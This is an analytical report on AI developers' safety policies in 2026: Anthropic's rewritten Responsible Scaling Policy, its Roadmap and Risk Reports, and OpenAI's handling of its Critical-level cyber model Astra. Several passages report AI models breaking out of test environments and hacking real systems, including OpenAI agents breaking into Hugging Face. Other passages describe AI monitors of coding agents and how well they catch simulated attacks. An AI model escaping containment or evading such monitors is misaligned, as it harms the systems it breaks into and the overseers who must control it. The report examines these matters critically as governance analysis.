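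Mowshowitz noticed that the appendix doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. He presumed that Anthropic would then go ahead. If it did so largely because of its competitors' actions, it would have to publish a comparison with them and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve explicitly, which is an improvement on the old policy, under which they were only told of such decisions. However, none of these requirements is about security.

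The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. A model could give expert teams serious help with a new biological weapon without doubling the pace of AI research. Neither promise to delay would apply to that model, even if Anthropic were years ahead. Only the promise to try to match a competitor's safeguard would still apply.

The appendix also reverses what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under the old policy, if the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had. Now a promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies, and developers know little about each other's unreleased models or security. If Anthropic had four serious competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence that each one is careful, its chance of getting that evidence for all four would be only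 41%.

GovAI describes the same reversal as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Karnofsky wrote that the appendix was meant to signal intentions and that its upsides and downsides were both "pretty low". He argued that a rule requiring a pause whenever Anthropic lacked evidence about its competitors might force the company to do something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea.

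In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the research threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, which could double much earlier. It also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so outsiders cannot tell from this statement when Anthropic will pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, there would be clear evidence it could show to governments and other companies when asking them to act too. Instead, it ended up in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more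 powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

At ASL-3, Anthropic could implement the safeguards while still unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, and it said it did so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". At ASL-4, the same rule might have halted its work for years on evidence that nobody else found convincing. This is a strong reason to change the rule about doubt, but a weaker one for dropping the standard. Anthropic could have kept security against states as a requirement and applied it only once there was good evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

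The company also cited the political climate, saying that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky played this reason down. He wrote that poor prospects for regulation were not new, and that he wanted the change mainly because the old policy was badly designed. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

GovAI concluded from the emphasis on politics that, if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it has been. Mowshowitz similarly complained in his first post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company's leaders had rarely said loudly and publicly that competition was forcing them to change plans.

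Anthropic quoted RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" to show how hard the higher tiers would be. But Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. The finding would be decisive if ASL-4 had required SL5. Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standard, so its requirements are unknown, although the company's early sketch of it in 2023 was extremely demanding.

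Karnofsky's better argument was about time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be the same.

This may well be right, but it means the old policy would have forced a pause, as an if-then commitment is supposed to. Karnofsky is therefore objecting to the pause itself, because he thinks it would be a bad idea for one company to stop while others carry on.

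He also worried about the promise's effect on people's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could be extremely damaging for Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed one or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

That is a serious problem with any strict promise when the company making it also does the measuring. The company can weaken the promise or let someone else do the measuring. Anthropic did promise outside review in version 3.0, but only for highly capable models and only if it heavily redacts its public report. Karnofsky explained that such reviews are new, that suitable reviewers are hard to find, and that Anthropic aimed to start the reviews earlier than required.

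ASL-4 also didn't motivate staff the way ASL-3 had. According to Karnofsky, the goal was so daunting that the company could either try long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compared the company to a runner, who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

Even the ASL-3 standard had confused people inside Anthropic. Some thought it was meant to stop skilled engineers with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets the standard on this second reading, even without the bandwidth limits that were a main focus of its security work. He also worries that concentrating on protecting weights led the company to neglect duller security improvements that help against many threats at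 once.

### What one developer's security achieves

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is about competition. It says that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others move ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

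Weight theft is a good test of the argument, because a thief needs only one copy of one good model. Suppose that several developers have models of about equal ability, and that a state has a 50% chance of stealing each one in a given year. Suppose also that security against states cuts that chance to 5%, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance that the state gets at least one model is then:

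| Developers with comparable models | None has the stronger security | Only one has it | All have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 19% |

With four developers, one company's expensive security lowers the chance of a theft by only six percentage points. The reduction may be even smaller, since a state that can break into one ordinary developer can probably break into the others. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's argument is strong for a company with several close competitors.

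This argument is much weaker for a developer in the lead. If only one developer has such a model, whether a state can steal one depends almost entirely on that developer's security, and Anthropic still promises to delay in this case. The appendix gives little guidance on the cases in between. If a developer is six months ahead of its competitors, a state can't steal a comparable model from anyone else during that time, but Anthropic doesn't say whether six months is a "significant lead".

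The old policy's escape clause dealt with this better, because it applied only when a less careful developer had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to pass the thresholds first. If it does, and a state steals the model, Anthropic can't argue that the state would have got an equally good one from another developer.

The argument also depends on how long it takes to reach SL4. Protecting weights removes a target for attackers, and it puts careless developers in front only if the work causes delay. A company that could reach SL4 without falling far behind would have good reason to do so whatever its competitors did. No developer has published an estimate of the time required.

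Every developer can reason in the same way. If all four decide that their own security makes little difference, the state's chance of success stays at 94%, when together they could have reduced it to 19%. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem, which is why it wants rules for the whole industry. But Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require something that developers already do, so a company that had reached SL4 would have made it easier for governments to require SL4. Mowshowitz used the same observation to argue against the retreat from commitments in general, and the argument seems especially strong here because no developer is known to have reached SL4.

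### What people had been told

TIME reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Mowshowitz, who collected much of the reaction, thought the Journal's version left a lot out but wasn't wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. He said Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead".

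Karnofsky supported nearly all of the changes and said he was excited about them. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that METR's original description of such policies suggested an escape clause. He had never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal. But he accepted that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

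Oliver Habryka, who had challenged Anthropic over its cloud providers, got that impression from Anthropic's staff. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. By his account, some told him at events that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't, and nearly all of them dismissed him when he replied that this was unachievable. He also remembers people arguing that America had to build powerful AI before China and, when he objected that China would simply steal the weights, citing Anthropic's promise.

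These are one critic's recollections, but some of the evidence is in writing. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early post by an Anthropic employee, presented responsible scaling policies as the concrete proposal that campaigners for an AI pause lacked. In an online exchange, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the security conditions could trigger one on their own. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the original policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. His words allow that reading, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause.

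Another employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that much of the 2023 text, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement, including his own. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an outside critic, suggested that Anthropic had used the policy to recruit people who cared about safety, Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment. He also disclosed that staff had been discussing something like version 3 since January 2025, before Anthropic published version 2.1 that March. Version 2.1 still required protection against states at AI R&D-5.

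People relied on the promise in choosing where to work and probably in deciding how much to worry about theft. Whether Anthropic broke it depends on whether the promise is taken to be what Anthropic wrote or what people expected. Anthropic had promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and to protect model weights against states once a model reached AI R&D-5, but it had never promised a particular set of defences against states. It had also reserved the right to amend the policy and, from 2024, to lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful.

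Anthropic's own staff had encouraged the expectation that the company would accept a costly pause rather than change the policy's text. The policy's wording didn't go that far, but the expectation was reasonable in 2023, when the policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before any model had reached the thresholds, and the board approved the change, so it doesn't seem to have violated the policy as written, but it did disappoint that expectation.

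Some of Anthropic's critics didn't want it to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz agreed on both points and gave the company credit for announcing the change early instead of waiting until it needed to release a model.

Anthropic could have kept the old text and invoked its escape clause later. Karnofsky opposed this because staff would have had two incompatible plans for security. He also doubted that invoking the clause would cause the public alarm some people hoped for. He expected little reaction, which would teach other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics could answer that the rewrite may teach developers the same thing. Invoking the clause would at least have required Anthropic to point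 to a particular competitor's conduct, which rewriting the policy did not.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

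They also suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its new safety goals. For security against states, such a promise would avoid most of Karnofsky's objections, because Anthropic could certainly keep it, it wouldn't depend on ambiguous tests or on what competitors do, and an auditor could check it. Anthropic instead published goals that it says are not hard commitments.

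## What has Anthropic done under the goals that replaced its requirements?

The goals are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page that Anthropic introduced with the rewritten policy in February 2026 and had changed on six dates by the end of October. Most have a target date, and Anthropic reports publicly whether it has met each goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to discuss any goal it misses in its next Risk Report. The company doesn't have to delay a model, delete one or stop training when it misses a goal, whereas the old policy required such steps if a model reached a threshold before the company's security was ready.

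Anthropic can also rewrite a goal, though it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening one just because it couldn't meet it. It wants the goals to be a "forcing function", a public deadline that makes departments cooperate and put other work aside, and it says the old policy did this for the ASL-3 protections. But missing the ASL-3 deadline would have had a consequence, because Anthropic's own rules barred it from releasing Claude Opus 4 without those protections.

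Anthropic kept one requirement in its policy, a promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But it now promises less about the result. The old standard required the company to be highly protected against most attackers. In the current Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises measures "at least as rigorous" as today's, and says it hopes and expects that these will keep it highly protected.

### The security goals and their record

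The Roadmap also has goals for deployment safeguards, alignment and policy. These are the ones that bear on the security of the models:

| Goal | Target date | Status after the update of 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed; announced on 2 April |
| Mock secure research environment: list the components needed, with a first analysis of costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security controls |
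| Prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Completed, and renamed "inference verification" |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, with AI reviewing them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added two areas in October |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old wordings, includes the February list of candidate moonshots. Several would have addressed the gaps critics had found in the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic considered continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs, a trial in which even its own researchers would reach models only through an interface, and a study of confidential computing throughout a model's life. It chose none of these as a moonshot, though it may be working on them elsewhere.

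One project Anthropic did choose, provable inference, attaches a kind of signature to a model's output to show which set of weights produced it. This would reveal that an attacker had secretly altered or swapped the model, but it would not stop an attacker from stealing the weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems, and it now signs all its internal model traffic. The signatures have caught one harmless glitch.

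The mock secure research environment is more relevant to theft. Anthropic wanted to simulate, on a very small scale, how its researchers would work on isolated networks with limited remote connections and strict physical security, and how much productivity they would lose. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them and begun putting the necessary controls into production. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". If it does, the project will have changed Anthropic's view of whether isolated networks are feasible, which is an important question and a better result than the inventory the company had promised.

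But Anthropic hasn't published the analysis of how much extreme security would reduce productivity. Outsiders need that figure most to judge whether a developer could protect its weights against states without losing too much productivity, and it is hard to see how publishing a rough percentage would help a thief.

The "eyes on everything" goal is meant to catch theft or sabotage by employees, outside attackers and AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows that the company was still far from this goal. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude made on their behalf. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software filtered out the common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. In an early test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks.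 But it covers only the company's coding agents, and keeping records of all critical development work would be a much bigger undertaking. Anthropic has not yet given its progress an interim grade.

The "leveling up" goal matters most for weight theft. Anthropic describes it as major hardening against attempts to compromise its weights and training. The October version keeps the description and the July 2027 date from the May version (Anthropic, 2026). The two new areas are physical security at data centres and computing platform security, which Anthropic says matter more as it builds its own data centres.

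Adding areas makes the goal more ambitious overall, but it could also let Anthropic finish fewer of the original items, because Anthropic promises only a "strong majority". Suppose the list had 20 items and a strong majority meant three quarters, so that Anthropic had to finish 15. With five more items, it would have to finish 19, but if it finished all five new ones, it would need only 14 of the original 20.

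### Did Anthropic make any goal easier?

Anthropic has postponed a security goal once. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of the mock environment was due, it delayed that phase by 138 days. It said it wanted to move people to the "leveling up" work, where it expected greater safety benefits.

This is a reasonable explanation, and the delay is smaller than it looks. In February Anthropic had said that each moonshot should give a working answer to its main questions within six months of starting, and 30 September was still inside that window. However, the first phase, originally a six-week planning exercise, took the whole six months.

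The grading was also a little generous. The project was supposed to include physical security controls on the same scale as the digital ones, but Anthropic set these aside "in favor of other work". In the archive it still marked the goal as completed on 30 September, though it disclosed the omission in the same entry.

Anthropic then took the moonshots off the Roadmap and set no new ones, although it had promised to set new goals whenever it achieved the old ones. Its policy still lists completing "significant" moonshot projects among its plans for models that can automate AI research. Its remaining open security goals are those it set for 2027.

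Anthropic's other goals have a mixed record. It finished one, on red-teaming its biological weapons filters, about three months early. That goal is a good example of how grading can work, because Anthropic had said in advance that an internal system must outperform the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. It then reported that the system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It retired an alignment goal 18 days after the target date, and admitted that it had tested its own arguments less extensively than it had intended. No security goal has a test as clear as the red-teaming one. Outsiders can't tell how many security improvements are on the list, how many Anthropic has finished, or who decides whether one is finished.

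### Changes to the policy after version 3.1

The policy has changed three more times since April. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The 19 October changes were to the Roadmap.

In version 3.2, Anthropic strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace a kind of expertise that perhaps only a few hundred specialists in the world have. This has little effect on Anthropic's own security, since it planned only ASL-3 protections for a model that crossed the threshold under either definition.

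Version 3.4 matters more because it changes the threshold for automated AI research, on which Anthropic's promises to delay its models depend. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic decided that only a doubling of the overall pace counts. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it, progress would continue at its old rate, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

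That makes sense as a guard against runaway acceleration, which Anthropic says is the threshold's purpose, but it makes less sense for theft. A state that steals the model gets a tool that doubles the pace of research, even if a chip shortage is hiding the effect at Anthropic.

Anthropic also reduced the number of employees to whom it promises to show the unredacted Risk Report, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200. Restricting sensitive information is good security practice, but it means fewer employees can compare the company's description of its defences with what they see at work.

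### What the Risk Reports disclose

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it published the first two in February and August 2026. The next is due by February 2027.

In February Anthropic claimed that stealing its weights would be "very challenging" for most attackers. As evidence it gave the list of ten controls, including hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, a rule that only approved company devices can access systems holding weights, and barriers against copying weights to outside storage. These controls are sensible, but listing them doesn't show that they work. Anthropic gave no results from test attacks, no bandwidth limit and no count of the people with access. It described its programme as an attempt to "broadly align" with common industry standards.

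One argument in the report is weak. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a thief would release a version of the model without safeguards, partly because the thief would have to do it without the company noticing and "taking action to shut it down". It is plausible that Anthropic would notice, but not that it could shut down a file that strangers had already copied. RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024. Anthropic attached a footnote to this argument but redacted it. It also redacted a passage on two-person approval, a whole subsection next to the one on weight security, and an entire appendix, all for reasons of public safety. Some of the redacted text might answer the objection.

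The August report ran to 186 pages and covered the company up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating for two of its four risks, though neither went above "low". One was the risk that its models help people make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February, and then discovered that the filters on some of its traffic had been off for eleven months. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor conversations had gone unfiltered.

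This was a failure of deployment safeguards, and the weights were not stolen, but it still affects how much to trust the security claims. In February Anthropic was wrongly confident in a safeguard that it could check at any time by sending the model a forbidden question. Anthropic would find it much harder to check whether its weights are safe from a capable thief.

The August report also disclosed an internal-only model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, describes the model as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model available to customers. The internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

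Such a model weakens the reasoning behind the May 2025 amendment, which relied on jailbreaks being more likely than theft. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't access, so the main dangers are theft and misuse from inside the company. The employees excluded from the ASL-3 standard are the people best placed to commit either.

### Who has checked any of this?

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on confidential material from Anthropic, examined the February report's claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim may still be true. The policy did not require the review, so Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting it.

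No outsider appears to have published a review of what the Risk Reports claim about weight security. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one in August, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not. He thought it should at least ask next time.

Anthropic has also promised since October 2024 to have an outside review of its procedures about once a year, so about two should have taken place by the end of October 2026. It does not seem to have announced any or published findings. It may have held them privately, since the policy doesn't require publication. This gap is strange because the system relies on openness, and a short statement naming the reviewer and the number of breaches it found would take little effort.

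### The engineers Anthropic moved to security

The most resource-intensive security work Anthropic has described in 2026 did not begin as a Roadmap goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company's security team started a company-wide effort in early April, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and Anthropic was using so many AI agents internally that its usual monitoring couldn't keep up.

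Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they contributed about 37 person-years of work.

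Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and tightened the isolated environments in which it runs its workloads. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This probably reduced the danger from insiders, even though the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover people with that kind of access. But in May 2025 Anthropic had described access to weights as temporary and subject to a colleague's approval, so it is a little surprising that it still had accounts with standing access to remove eleven months later. Some of them may have belonged to software or had access only to customer data.

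Anthropic published the post because of a different failure, which it had disclosed in July. Its models had broken into real computer systems during safety tests at an outside company, where someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to these incidents, but conceded that the spring effort had missed such tests and that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He doubts that the company would notice a misbehaving model as reliably as it claims. Anthropic is also counting on monitoring to catch a patient thief, so the same doubt applies there. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments,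 in some cases for several weeks, and began blocking escape attempts as they happen.

### Has public grading worked like a requirement?

The security team started the hardening effort in April, and Anthropic changed the Roadmap in May to fit it. This order suggests that the Roadmap did not cause the effort. Anthropic also had good reasons to protect a valuable model from theft, and it would have had them without a public goal.

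This is close to what Mowshowitz predicted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he found some good details in the first Roadmap but thought it was mostly very high-level and unlikely to bind the company in any important way. He read it as a list of Anthropic's worries and plans. GovAI valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency but pointed out that they largely rely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

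Mowshowitz was also sceptical about the Risk Reports at first, but the August report changed his mind. He found some of its disclosures alarming and noted that Anthropic did not have to make them. He now takes the company's safety documents seriously but not literally. He would expect Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act if a model was obviously dangerous but fell short of the threshold. He still thinks a company should honour its thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because that is what makes them commitments.

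In 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had skipped the physical security controls, fallen short on an alignment goal and misjudged a risk rating. It might have found each of these harder to admit if the admission had stopped a product launch. This candour is a gain, and it supports Holden Karnofsky's argument that hard requirements distort a company's judgement of itself.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic's security improvements may come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its main goal for protecting weights is not due until July. If both forecasts are right, Anthropic could spend several months with a model that many governments would want to steal before it finishes the improvements it considers necessary. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop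 until its security was good enough. Now, unless it clearly led its competitors or they all had strong safeguards, it would only have to explain itself in the next Risk Report.

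## Did OpenAI's security requirements hold when a model approached its highest risk level?

Anthropic rewrote its security commitment before any of its models reached the thresholds that called for security against states. OpenAI's old commitment was still in force when GPT-6 Astra reached the top level of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Astra is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI slowed work on it in August 2026 and released it on 3 September.

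### The 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) introduced four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would score each model twice, with and without its safeguards.

OpenAI based its security requirement on a model's first score, the one without safeguards. It promised to harden its security by the time that score reached "high", to keep anyone from getting around the safeguards by stealing the model. Its security team would choose the measures, which might include giving only a short list of named people access to the weights.

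OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was "medium" or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. If a model was still "critical" with its safeguards on, OpenAI could only work on making it safer.

OpenAI illustrated the rules with a hypothetical forecast that a model would become "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. In the example, the company stops training the model until it has safeguards that bring the score down to "high", and it protects the weights against "all newly relevant actors". If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms the result. The example is close to what happened with Astra, but OpenAI had replaced the text by then.

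### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the two scores and the two lower levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached High or Critical capability, and then whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security at High | Hardened against theft; the security team chooses how | A list of security practices |
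| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards bring it down to "medium" | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards bring it down to "high" | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |

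OpenAI's list of security controls for High capability covers threat modelling, layered defences, access limited by job, round-the-clock monitoring, test attacks and outside audits. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, but OpenAI says only that access to a model "may require" extra approvals. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers its defences must stop or how well they have to work. In that respect its commitment is weaker than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, though it covers "external and internal adversaries" without excluding any class of insider.

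It is unclear how far the list binds OpenAI. The list begins with "We will require the following practices", but it is in an appendix that OpenAI introduces as a set of illustrative examples.

OpenAI's framework listed no security requirements for the Critical level, just as Anthropic had listed none for ASL-4. But OpenAI said it would stop development if a model reached Critical before those requirements were written. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

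One change made the framework stricter. In 2023, a model was "critical" in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. From 2025, it only had to be able to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model also qualified if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

The decision process stayed much the same. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains, though the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI says the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it.

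OpenAI also dropped its 2023 plan for yearly safety drills to practise for fast-moving emergencies, and chose to test its safeguards continuously instead.

### The clause about less careful rivals

The 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI summarized this in one sentence of its announcement, and critics focused on that sentence. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

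The clause itself is more demanding than that sentence. It requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to show this. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause did not require the company to remain more protective than anyone else.

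These conditions would be very hard to meet for security against theft. Developers disclose so little about how they protect their models' weights that OpenAI could hardly prove its own protection was better than a rival's.

But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, which considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgement. If a careless rival has already released a similar model, the group could find that OpenAI's release adds little risk and recommend it, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

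### The first models that OpenAI treated as High

The first model OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI did so in July 2025, in the biology category. It later said that it had strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and deployed "additional security controls" as its models neared the threshold.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had warned that this was coming. According to Particle News, the success rate of OpenAI's models on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The security measures OpenAI named included tighter access, limits on outgoing data, hardened infrastructure and monitoring. These are sensible defences against theft, but OpenAI gave no figures that would show how strict they were.

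OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, gives the fullest public description of how OpenAI protects its weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access, and uses multi-party approval. It also screens staff and monitors for unusual behaviour by insiders. But the document lists the same protections for every model it covers, so a reader can't tell what OpenAI adds when a model moves from High to Critical.

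### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening security on its research systems when Astra's first results came in.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which listed stricter controls: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

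Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. Several stoppages had overlapped, and they had different causes:

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | Resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models meant for release | The July incident | Two weeks |
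| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The July incident and the early findings on Astra | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new controls | The early findings on Astra | From 7 August, with many workloads still stopped on 18 August |

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI said its safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

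OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

### Did the framework force OpenAI to stop?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards. This is correct for the work OpenAI paused on 7 August. Under the framework's 2025 version, a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safety and security controls during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI suspected that Astra was at that level, so it could not continue work that lacked those controls.

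It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt. It never stopped all development of Astra. On 18 August, some Astra training and testing was running under the new controls, though OpenAI had only started to implement the stronger security requirements it had defined since the July incident.

Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only once OpenAI had formally decided that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had until 1 September to define its standard. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI needed a finished standard that day, and it hasn't said whether it had one. Anthropic's old policy would have removed this ambiguity, because it treated a model as having crossed a threshold if the company couldn't rule that out. OpenAI has sometimes taken the same precaution, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require it.

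The framework also doesn't explain what counts as having "specified" a standard. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the standard or get anyone else to approve it. The company could have written one on 6 August and complied fully, and outsiders would have no way to know.

OpenAI did not update the framework before a model reached Critical, as it had expected to. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, and it designated Astra using the 2025 thresholds. This was not quite a broken promise, since OpenAI had written "we expect". But the update was the obvious place to publish a security standard for Critical models, which outsiders could have examined before OpenAI needed it.

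Nothing in the framework seems to have required the two-week training pause. It calls for a review, not a stop, when OpenAI finds evidence that a safeguard isn't working. OpenAI paused after a real accident, and wrote that it now needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. So the threshold explains only part of the slowdown.

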